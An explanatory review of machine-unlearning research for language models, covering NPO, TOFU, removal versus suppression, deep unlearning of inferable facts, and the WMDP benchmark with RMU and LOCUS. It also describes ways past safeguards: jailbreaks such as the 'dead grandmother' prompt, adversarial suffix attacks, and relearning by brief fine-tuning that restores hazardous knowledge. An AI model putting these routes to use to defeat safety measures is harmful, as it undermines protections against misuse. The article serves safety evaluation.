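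The method weights each answer separately, so it stops training against answers the model has already unlearned and continues with the rest. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule instead used an average over all the passages. Later work on preference training supports the same idea. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), making an already improbable answer even less probable brings little benefit and can distort the other probabilities, so the update should be weaker for such answers.

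Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple two-class model whose forget examples have little in common. They prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. The weights still drift under NPO, but more slowly. Zhang and colleagues consider some drift necessary, since unlearning has to change the model.

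They tested NPO by training Llama-2-7B-chat on the 200 invented authors in TOFU and then unlearning some of them. A run passed if a statistical test showed no significant difference between the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten authors and that of a model trained without them. When they removed 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. When they removed 10 per cent, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed while largely preserving utility. It also passed at 20 and 30 per cent, but at 50 and 90 per cent it passed only after they raised the weight on the retain set to 5 and 12 respectively.

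The retain set helped with forgetting as well as with utility. When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 2 in the 10 per cent task, the model came closer to the retrained one on the forgotten authors, but at a weight of 5 it was further away again. They suspect that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. This fits the outputs. The model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently and in the usual style but with the wrong details, while models unlearned by gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish.

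This result counts against Yao and colleagues' goal. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions on the forget set had moved from the original model's. This distance grew sharply under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. The models that moved less were better, so answering as differently as possible is the wrong aim when a retrained model is the standard.

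NPO reduces the overshoot that Zhao and colleagues describe but does not eliminate it. In their linear model, the weight multiplies s. With s = 0.9 and a weight of a half, the gap falls from nine times the retrained model's error to 0.8 times. On the handwritten digits, though, NPO with β = 0.1 was barely closer to the retrained network than unweighted ascent with the same retain training, because its weights had hardly fallen. The closest match came from SimNPO, a variant that needs no reference model and adjusts for the length of the answer. Its weights had dropped to about 0.0001, which in effect switched off the ascent and left almost nothing except training on the retain set. Zhao and colleagues had made their retrained network in nearly the same way, with 500 steps of retain-set training from the original weights.

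## Forgetting data and forgetting a capability are different goals

Early researchers used the word "unlearning" for making a model lose a passage, a fact, a bad habit or a skill, and a method that achieves one of these may not help with the others. Yao and colleagues wanted their models to lose different things than Zhang and colleagues did, and the two groups also judged success differently. Yao and colleagues accepted a row of blank characters as a successful output. That output would have failed the test Zhang and colleagues used for negative preference optimisation, which compared each unlearned model with one trained without the forget set.

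### Three standards and one blank answer

In a hypothetical case, a developer makes a model unlearn a novel that contains the sentence "The inn at the crossroads had belonged to Marta Quill since the flood." When a user asks who owns the inn, the model replies with twenty blank spaces.

The model has forgotten by Yao and colleagues' standard. They want its output to differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, and for copyrighted text they accept unreadable strings.

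The model probably also passes the test that Jang and colleagues proposed, which requires extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy to be no higher than the average for unseen text. If the model also produces blanks when someone types in passages from the novel, both scores fall to about zero, which passes because the test sets no lower limit.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model that predicts as if it had never been trained on the books, and the blank reply fails that standard. A model never trained on the novel would still produce English. It might make up an innkeeper or reply that it has no information about the story, but it would assign almost no probability to a run of twenty blanks.

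Other replies divide the standards differently:

| Reply | No more familiar than unseen text (Jang) | As if it had never read the novel (Eldan and Russinovich) | Far from the unwanted answer (Yao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty blank spaces | pass | fail | pass |
| "A retired sailor called Tom Reeve" | pass | pass | pass |
| "Marta Quill" | pass | fail | fail |
| The novel's own sentence, which the model also read in several reviews | fail | pass | fail |

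"Marta Quill" passes the first test because it is far shorter than the ten-token run that Jang and colleagues count as an extraction. The last reply passes the second test because a model trained on the reviews but not the novel could also reproduce the sentence.

Each standard fits the problem its inventors wanted to solve. Jang and colleagues wanted to stop someone from typing the start of a private passage and getting the rest, and blank output does stop that. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to undo training on particular books, so the right reply is what the model would have said if it had never been trained on them. Yao and colleagues wanted to stop abusive and dangerous answers. They also object to Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method because the unlearned model may call Harry Potter an actor, and they argue that no answer is better than a wrong one.

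The problem also arises outside language models. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting differently for each of three tasks: removing a bias, undoing the confusion that mislabelled examples cause, and protecting a user's privacy.

### From a passage to a capability

The possible targets of unlearning range roughly from text that a developer can find in the training set to abilities that the model didn't learn from any particular document.

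A verbatim passage is the easiest unlearning target to specify. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a training document that states Susan's phone number, which they call observed information because the model processes it directly during training. A developer can search for the number, delete every copy and retrain, so that the deleted copies have no influence on the weights. Sharded training gives the same guarantee with less computation.

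A fact is harder to remove, because a model can infer facts it never read. Suppose one training document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document contains that statement. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information. The inference may be false, since Carlos might join the party by video call. A developer who searches for documents that state where Carlos will be finds nothing to delete. It can also be unclear what unlearning a fact should cover. Ken Liu asks, for example, whether unlearning Joe Biden includes unlearning the colour of his cat.

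Concepts such as Spiderman or an artist's style combine many facts and associations. Liu points out that an artist can hand over samples of their work but can't collect all of it from the internet, along with other people's adaptations. Bogen and colleagues call Spiderman, Cubism, justice and mathematical reasoning "higher-order concepts", but concede that the boundary between these and simpler latent information is somewhat arbitrary.

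A behaviour, such as insulting users, depends on how a model uses the information it has learned. A model can store thousands of insults and never produce one, so a developer can change the behaviour without removing any of that information.

A capability is at the far end of the scale. Suppose a model learned to add from a million worked sums, including 27 + 45 = 72. A developer deletes that sum and retrains the model without it. This removes the example's influence completely, but the new model will still answer 72 because the other 999,999 sums taught it how to carry the one. To make it fail, the developer would have to delete so many sums that the model could no longer add at all.

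Bogen and colleagues give a more worrying example of the same kind, a high school chemistry course whose individual lessons are harmless but which together contain enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all of that material to prevent the derivation would probably remove far too much. Deleting documents therefore works well when only those documents contain the information, and badly when much of the remaining data supports the same ability.

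### How researchers came to separate the two

In December 2023, Stephen Casper (scasper on LessWrong) set out a research agenda in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. He was concerned about latent capabilities, meaning things a model can still do after developers have trained it not to. He argued that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes outward behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. He wanted methods that would leave a model with only the abilities its job requires, either by choosing the training data carefully or by changing the model's internal mechanisms.

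The first version of the essay listed two things a developer might want a model to lose: facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. A reader, Thomas Kwa, replied that GPT-4's knowledge of programming is neither. It doesn't reduce to a list of facts, yet it seems possible to remove. Casper agreed and added skills as a third item. He uses "capability" for all three, which is broader than its meaning in this reference.

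In the same discussion, a commenter called aog explained why existing research would not solve the problem by default. The 2023 competition on unlearning face images asked entrants to remove the influence of particular photographs. But a developer who can trace dangerous knowledge to particular documents could leave them out before training. The harder case is a model that learns to advise on cyberattacks or biological weapons from ordinary textbooks on computing and biology. Another commenter thought that deleting the traceable documents might still help, because the model would then have to reason its way to the dangerous answer in writing, which may be easier to monitor.

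Casper also doubted that fictional worlds make good tests. One reader had recommended them because a story's facts have few connections to other knowledge. Casper thought this could be a weakness, since the subjects that matter for safety, such as biotechnology, overlap with others. He suggested matching a set of textbooks with a set of exams, then unlearning one textbook at a time and testing the model on every exam. This would show whether a method that removed knowledge of biotechnology also damaged knowledge of mathematics and physics.

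Two months later, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey Casper co-wrote, included both goals in one definition. It defines unlearning as eliminating the influence of chosen targets and removing "associated model capabilities", while preserving performance on everything else. The survey considers the influence of data more important for intellectual property, and capabilities more relevant to safety.

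The ability to add does not belong to one set of data and will not disappear along with it, so the word "associated" is misleading. Liu and colleagues describe the two goals as intertwined and note that the scope of an unlearning request is often unclear. Setting that scope requires deciding which facts imply which others. They also read the Harry Potter paper as an attempt to stop the model from producing Potter content regardless of where it learned that content, including from blog posts and news articles. That is a different goal from imitating a model that had never trained on the novels.

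In May 2024, Ken Liu divided the reasons for unlearning along similar lines. In what he calls access revocation, someone wants their data back, and the developer may have to prove that the model no longer uses it. In model correction, the developer wants to fix a fault, such as toxic language or dangerous knowledge, and can accept a method without a formal guarantee if it works well enough. Liu compares the data in revocation to a cheesecake of Alice's that Bob has already eaten. Alice would rather be paid for the cheesecake than have Bob restored to his state before he ate it, and Liu suggests that paying people for their data might likewise be better than unlearning it.

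### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues made the most thorough case for keeping the goals separate. The group of more than thirty researchers in machine learning, law and policy published it in December 2024 and extended it in 2025. They distinguish removal, which eliminates the effect of training data on a model, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They avoid calling retraining and sharding "exact unlearning" because a reader might conclude that such methods can exactly unlearn anything, including a concept.

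They classify most unlearning methods for language models as suppression. They include Yao and colleagues' method and negative preference optimisation in this group because neither offers any assurance about the training data. They think such methods, like filters on a chatbot's output, have more in common with alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want, than with unlearning. They then describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

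Suppressing an output is not a substitute for removing training data, because the information may remain in the weights and affect what the model writes in other contexts. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data, making the model unlikely to repeat it probably isn't enough to comply.

Removing information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce it. A model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, so it could produce that one by chance. This is a weak example, though, because a model picking seven digits at random would produce a given local number only once in ten million attempts on average, and nothing would connect the number to its owner.

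A developer who wants an image generator to forget Spiderman could delete every copyrighted picture of him from the training data, and the model might still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. If the developer also deletes those, and then everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, the model loses far more than Spiderman. It isn't obvious where between these extremes the developer should stop. Using a retrained model as the standard has the same problem, because someone has to decide what to leave out before training it.

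Bogen and colleagues support this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copies of copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a recognisable one. This is a single image, and not from a language model, but it is direct evidence that a model can reproduce a character without being trained on any of the copies that a rights holder would think to have deleted.

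This also weakens an argument an AI company might make in court. The company could retrain its model without a plaintiff's work, show that the output hardly changes, and conclude that the work did not cause the output. Bogen and colleagues reject this inference because the remaining data may include other copies or adaptations of the work. Showing that the output does change may not prove the plaintiff's case either, since two models trained on identical data can also give different outputs.

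The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a medical model without one patient's record. The model has still trained on the records of similar patients, so if a user types in her address and a few other details, it may infer her illness. Deleting her record removes neither the details in the prompt nor the other patients' data. A prompt can also supply the material that the model unlearned, and the model can then reason with it as before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning".

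Even when a model's outputs are controlled, people can still misuse the ones it gives. Someone who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only the details of one harmless reaction. No change to the model can prevent this without also making it refuse chemistry students who ask about the same reaction.

The last mismatch is that both deleting data and suppressing outputs tend to damage other information, often in ways that are hard to predict. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers shouldn't expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to wanting a general-purpose computer that can run every program except the harmful ones. A machine too limited to help design a bioweapon, such as a toaster, also has few other uses.

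Most of this argument is about what unlearning could achieve in principle, and it is convincing on that point, but it gives little idea of how often the failures occur. A method that usually prevents a model from drawing Spiderman might still be useful to a rights holder.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), use the same two words but sort methods by what their inventors intended. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge inside the model. Suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict what the model does with the knowledge, which may remain. Ren and colleagues put gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation in the removal group. Their suppression group contains training on incorrect labels, training the model to refuse, and special instructions in the prompt. The Harry Potter method would presumably belong with training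 on incorrect labels.

The two papers therefore reach opposite conclusions about gradient ascent, because one classifies methods by what they guarantee and the other by their intended purpose. Classifying by purpose is unreliable, though, because the same update rule can serve either goal. Yao and colleagues, for example, used gradient ascent but stated their goal entirely in terms of outputs. Ren and colleagues also report growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression.

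Their formal definition does not separate the two goals either. The criterion is how close the model's output probabilities come to those of a retrained model, and a developer may bring them closer by adding text to the prompt. A well-written instruction could therefore count as perfect unlearning without any change to the weights.

### When suppression is enough

Users of a chatbot see its answers and never its weights, so what the weights contain may not matter. Bogen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They think that people often want suppression, and that researchers who hope to influence policy might do better to work on it. Courts and regulators could require reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

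European privacy law already has a precedent for making data harder to find without necessarily requiring its deletion. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove links about a person from Google's search results. Google had to remove the links from its search engine's EU versions and at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them by searching for the person's name. A chatbot that no longer gives out someone's address offers roughly the same protection.

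For some behaviours, suppression is the better goal. In the comments on Casper's essay, RogerDearnaley argued that a model trained not to deceive should still understand deception, because otherwise it can't notice when a user is manipulating it. Without that understanding, a model would presumably be easier to fool with tricks like one common at the time, in which users asked it to give dangerous instructions in the voice of a dead grandmother.

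Suppression is not enough when the complaint is about the use of the data. If a company trained a model on someone's medical records without consent, filtering the model's answers doesn't address that complaint. Retraining without the records might, even if the model can still make guesses about the person from other people's data.

Suppression also depends on who controls the system. A company that runs its own chatbot can check every answer before a user sees it. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run the model and choose whether to install a filter. Filters must also be able to recognise what they block. A system that never shows Spiderman must contain something that can recognise him. Facebook ran into this problem when it tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent. It asked victims to upload the pictures to a separate tool so that it could find copies.

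Who controls the model may explain a disagreement over dangerous knowledge. Liu and colleagues treat safety as the main reason to remove capabilities, while Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression. Suppression could be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers, if determined users can't get around it, but it offers much less protection for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

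### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that has lost a fact can sometimes infer it from other facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from Harry Potter. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings might still infer it if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

The goal of deep unlearning is to bring a model's confidence in a target fact, and in every supporting path, below a chosen threshold. A supporting path is a chain of other facts that together imply the target. The model's confidence in a path is its confidence in the path's weakest fact, since the inference needs all of them.

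This definition requires more than retraining without the deleted data. If a developer deleted every sentence stating that Ron and Ginny are siblings and retrained, the new model would still learn who their parents are and could infer that they are siblings. It would meet the original definition of unlearning but not this one.

Unlearning every supporting fact would do a lot of damage, so Wang and colleagues look for the cheapest set that breaks all the paths. Here is the calculation for Ron and Ginny, with invented confidences:

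| Path | Fact about Ron | Fact about Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| through Arthur | Arthur is Ron's father, 0.95 | Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.90 |
| through Molly | Molly is Ron's mother, 0.92 | Molly is Ginny's mother, 0.80 |

Removing one fact is enough to break a path. The method minimizes the total confidence of the facts it removes, so it picks the less certain fact in each row, for a total of 1.70. Mathematicians call this selection a minimum cut. To hide that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the developer then trains the model to forget not only that fact but also that Arthur is Ginny's father and Molly is her mother.

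Finding the paths takes much of the work, because a model's answers don't include everything it associates with a person. Besides asking the model directly, Wang and colleagues used a tool called the Jacobian lens to read possible names from its intermediate calculations. Adding the lens raised the share of targets with at least one verified path from 76 to 93 per cent for Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google.

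The tests used Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, with 100 Harry Potter facts for each model. The path score measures how far confidence in the supporting paths has dropped. A path whose confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 0.75, and a path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The second number in each cell is the share of answers about nearby facts that unlearning left unchanged.

| Model and method | Target facts only | Targets and all supporting facts found | Targets and the minimum cut |
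|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

The minimum cut weakened the supporting paths in every case and usually preserved more nearby facts than unlearning all the supporting facts did. But the perfect score in the third row comes from a badly damaged model. None of its answers about nearby facts matched the original model's, and its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 0.814 to zero. Any wrong answer on a path earns a full score, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. Similarly, a model that printed only blanks met Yao and colleagues' standard.

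The first column only partly supports the claim that ordinary unlearning leaves supporting knowledge intact. Training Qwen to forget only the targets had already weakened the paths considerably, presumably because the updates spilled over to related facts. When Wang and colleagues instead trained only a small set of added weights, gradient ascent on the targets scored just 0.109. Three of the five methods they tried had negative scores, meaning the model became more confident of the supporting facts.

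The score also does not show whether the model can combine supporting facts to recover the target, which was the question that motivated the work. It measures only the model's confidence in those facts, using multiple-choice questions. A model might retain both parents and never make the inference, or it might infer the target by a route that the search missed. Lower confidence on a multiple-choice question could also reflect suppression rather than forgetting.

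Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting paths, so these facts were unusually easy to infer. The method worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average path score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, possibly because the search missed more of the paths for the added targets. Each target was a single relationship in a well-documented fictional world. The facts supporting the ability to design a toxic molecule would include much of ordinary chemistry.

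## Removing hazardous knowledge by disturbing internal representations

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, published in March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues, more than fifty researchers in all, tried to remove expertise from language models that could help someone plan a biological, chemical or computer attack. The texts they chose to unlearn were mostly published scientific papers and public code. No one had asked for their data to be removed, but the researchers were worried about what someone could do with the model's answers.

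Developers already trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users kept finding jailbreaks. Li and colleagues reasoned that a jailbreak would achieve little if the model no longer had the knowledge. Successful unlearning therefore meant that the model failed questions about a whole subject, whichever passages it had learned the answers from. They proposed that a company run the unlearning before offering a model online, where users see only the output. The company could keep the original for vetted people, such as researchers working on defences.

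### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. AI companies and governments had similar tests, but these were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse, so outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards. The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that did much of the work.

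A public test of dangerous knowledge could reveal some of that knowledge. Experts therefore removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The remaining questions are a proxy, because they test knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. The researchers kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and later used them to check the proxy.

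The researchers wanted a method that could remove a whole subject given only samples of it, so they did not train on the questions. The biology forget set was a collection of research papers. The computer security set came from a keyword search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers kept the passages that another language model rated most relevant. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model.

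### Two terms, one layer

A language model first turns each token of text into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn produces a new list for every token, using that token and the ones before it. These numbers are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change with the input text, so "lamb" has different activations in a nursery rhyme than on a menu. Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the experiment, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations per token.

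The methods in the earlier sections all change the model by way of its output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations partway through the calculation. Write h(t) for the list of activations at a chosen layer for token t, and ‖v‖² for the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list v. The first term uses hazardous text:

forget loss = average over tokens t of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

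Here u is a random list of numbers, scaled to length 1 and then fixed for the whole of training, and c sets how far to push. Minimising this term drives the activations on every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. The second term uses ordinary text and penalises any departure from the original model's activations:

retain loss = average over tokens t of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. For Zephyr, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Suppose, for example, that each token had only two activations and that u were (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token at (1, 0) has a forget loss of 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35, and moving it to the target reduces that to zero. If the same update shifts an ordinary token from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), the retain loss is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α gives 12,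 which offsets about a third of the reduction in forget loss.

Unlike the gradient ascent objective, the forget loss has a lowest possible value, so nothing in it rewards pushing the weights without limit.

The program computes both terms at a single layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. These are layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B. In these layers, it changes only the blocks that process each token separately, where the researchers believed models store knowledge. To unlearn two subjects, it alternates between a step on biology and a step on computer security.

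Li and colleagues first explained the effect differently. Their March 2024 release used a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well, because the method worked by making the activations too large for the later layers to process. The researchers then stopped using the novice direction and renamed the method. The possible random directions are similar to one another, since every number in u starts out between 0 and 1. Two such vectors have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

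### Scores before and after

The researchers tested three open models. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, also with four options. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's conversation out of ten. Each cell gives the scores before and after RMU, as percentages except for MT-Bench. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
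| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
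| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

A model that answers a share k of the questions from knowledge and chooses at random on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the share of biology questions answered from knowledge fell from 67 to 8 per cent for Yi and from 66 to 12 per cent for Mixtral. With 1,273 questions, random choice would score within about 2.4 points of 25 per cent 95 times in 100. All three biology scores are close to chance but well outside that range. The models may have kept some knowledge, or the wording of the options may give some answers away.

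None of the three earlier methods tested on Zephyr came close. Yao and colleagues' three-part method left biology accuracy at 59.5 per cent, while MMLU fell to 44.7 and MT-Bench to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Two methods designed for image classifiers did better on WMDP but lowered MMLU by 7 and 17 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all three, since Li and colleagues had to adapt them. Yao and colleagues designed theirs for questions with bad answers, but Li and colleagues applied it to document excerpts cut to 200 characters.

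The overall MMLU score greatly understates the harm to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr and Yi dropped to about chance on virology, which medical students need, and Yi lost half its score on computer security. The choice of retain set contributed to this. Li and colleagues had collected general biology and programming texts to protect these subjects, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because training on similar text restored the hazardous knowledge. They used Wikipedia articles instead, which did little to help the method separate harmless virology from hazardous virology.

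They released a version of the textbook-and-exam experiment that Casper had proposed three months earlier, using the more clearly defined subjects of economics, law and physics. Unlearning the physics textbooks lowered physics scores considerably and changed mathematics scores only slightly.

### From chance-level answers to a lost capability

The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer. A model that has lost the knowledge will get about a quarter of the questions right, but so will one that still has the knowledge and stops working whenever the subject comes up, for example by always answering A. RMU is designed to make activations on hazardous text unusable, so the second explanation needs to be ruled out.

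Li and colleagues tried to recover the hazardous knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. At every layer, they trained a probe on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that RMU does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially".

That conclusion goes too far. The probes show that the information is hard to find in the activations, which RMU deliberately disturbs, but they don't examine the weights. RMU left the weights in 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged, so any information stored in those layers is still there. Li and colleagues partly concede this, writing elsewhere in the paper that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also found that further training on the computer security forget set restored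 the lost score.

An automated attack that searches for a string of nonsense to add to a prompt until the model complies made the original Yi model answer in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps and seven hours of the same attack, the unlearned model still produced only gibberish. This is useful evidence for a company that keeps its weights private, but it comes from only two prompts. The gibberish also suggests that the model was failing to process the question, since a person who has never studied virology can still write a sentence about it.

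Simpler prompts are sometimes better at recovering the knowledge. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods, including RMU, and recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge just by telling the models which words in the question to focus on.

Even if the model really can't answer the benchmark questions, they are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The 122 private questions, which cover more sensitive material left out of the benchmark, were meant to test whether unlearning extends beyond the public ones. Zephyr scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect did extend to that material. But the private questions came from the same process and have the same format. The biology forget set also included the papers from which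 the researchers had generated the public questions. Because RMU trained on those papers, though not on the questions themselves, the scores show less about hazardous biology from other sources.

To help with an attack, a model would need to plan, notice mistakes and adapt to whatever equipment was available, and four-option questions test little of this. A common objection is that the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it. Their reply is a reason to measure knowledge, but it doesn't show how much a 40-point drop reduces the danger.

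The 25 per cent target isn't based on a reference model either. A model retrained without the forget papers might still answer many of the questions using what it learned from textbooks and reviews, and nobody knows whether it would score 30 per cent or 60. If the purpose is to reduce misuse, a score below the retrained model's is welcome, but then developers can't use the retrained model to decide when to stop unlearning. A developer could build a reference model by filtering the training data beforehand, but would have to decide what to leave out, which is the problem Bogen and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues made one such decision when they chose their papers and keywords, and the virology scores show some of the damage it did.

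### Finding the capability before changing it

Researchers kept using WMDP despite these doubts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its method by accuracy on WMDP and compares it with RMU. In the same month, Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, used WMDP to test a more selective method called LOCUS. RMU's developers had chosen a layer by trying many and comparing the scores, whereas LOCUS first looks for the parts of the model that produce the right answers.

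1. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For each component of the model, it copies the activations from the harmless question into the run on the hazardous one and measures how far the correct answer's logit falls relative to the others. It also makes the reverse swap. It keeps the fifth of the components with the largest combined effect, then repeats the search at a finer scale inside them.
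2. In the components that remain, it finds the few directions in which activations on hazardous and harmless questions differ most, and removes from them whatever overlaps with directions that ordinary text uses. It then changes the component's weights W so that they ignore what is left.
3. It trains for 100 steps to lower the remaining score, changing only 1 per cent of the weights in those components. Before each step, it subtracts the part of the update that would most affect ordinary performance.

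The change in the second step is

new W = W(I − λQQᵀ)

where I leaves the input as it is, the columns of Q are the hazardous directions, and λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of them to remove. If Q were the single direction (1, 0) and λ were 1, an input of (3, 2) would reach the weights as (0, 2).

The capability was only loosely concentrated. In Qwen3-8B, the most important 20 per cent of components accounted for about 58 per cent of the measured effect, and the rest was spread through the model. Changing the located components reduced accuracy more than changing the same number of random ones, at least when the number was small.

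| Model | Method | Average WMDP accuracy (%) | General performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | original | 62.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | gradient ascent | 39.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | LOCUS | 38.9 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | original | 58.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | gradient ascent | 40.2 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | LOCUS | 39.9 | 95.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | original | 56.7 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | gradient ascent | 41.3 | 88.1 |
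| Phi-4-mini | LOCUS | 40.7 | 95.5 |

LOCUS removes about as much knowledge as gradient ascent and does less damage. It is also selective among the three subjects. When Das and Roy targeted only biology in Qwen, its biology score fell from 64.8 to 37.8 per cent, while its computer security and chemistry scores each fell by less than a point. However, they report only an overall MMLU score, so a collapse in virology like the one RMU caused would not show up.

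All these scores remain well above chance. By the guessing formula, Qwen could still answer about 19 per cent of the questions without guessing, down from 49 per cent. Das and Roy also used most of the WMDP questions to locate and remove the capability, and kept only a fifth for the test. This gave them an advantage that Li and colleagues had ruled out.

They also ran linear probes, and the result weakens the earlier argument from probes. In the altered layers of Qwen, a probe identified the right biology answer only about 31.5 per cent of the time. The model itself answered correctly 37.8 per cent of the time, so it was using information that the probe missed.

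Das and Roy then trained the unlearned models on 100 biology examples, adding a small set of new weights. Qwen's accuracy on the biology questions, originally 64.8 per cent, recovered as follows:

| Method | Before further training | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Representation-based method | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
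| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

LOCUS slowed the recovery considerably, but after 100 steps the model had regained about three quarters of what it had lost, and its score was still rising. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS makes recovery harder, not that it deletes knowledge permanently. An attacker would need little extra time or computing to overcome this resistance. Das and Roy's 100 steps of unlearning took less than 12 minutes on one data-centre chip, and anyone who had the weights could keep training for longer.

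## Measuring forgetting against a model that never saw the data

Most early researchers had no retrained language model to compare an unlearned one with, so they used substitutes such as an average over unseen text. In January 2024, the TOFU benchmark made the comparison possible in a small, artificial case where retraining takes little compute.

### The retraining standard in symbols

Because training is partly random, the retraining standard compares two distributions: the models that an unlearning method would produce over many runs, and the models that training without the forget set would produce. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their report on the 2023 competition to unlearn face images, give a formal version. For every set R of possible models, both of these lines must hold:

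Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) is in R] + δ

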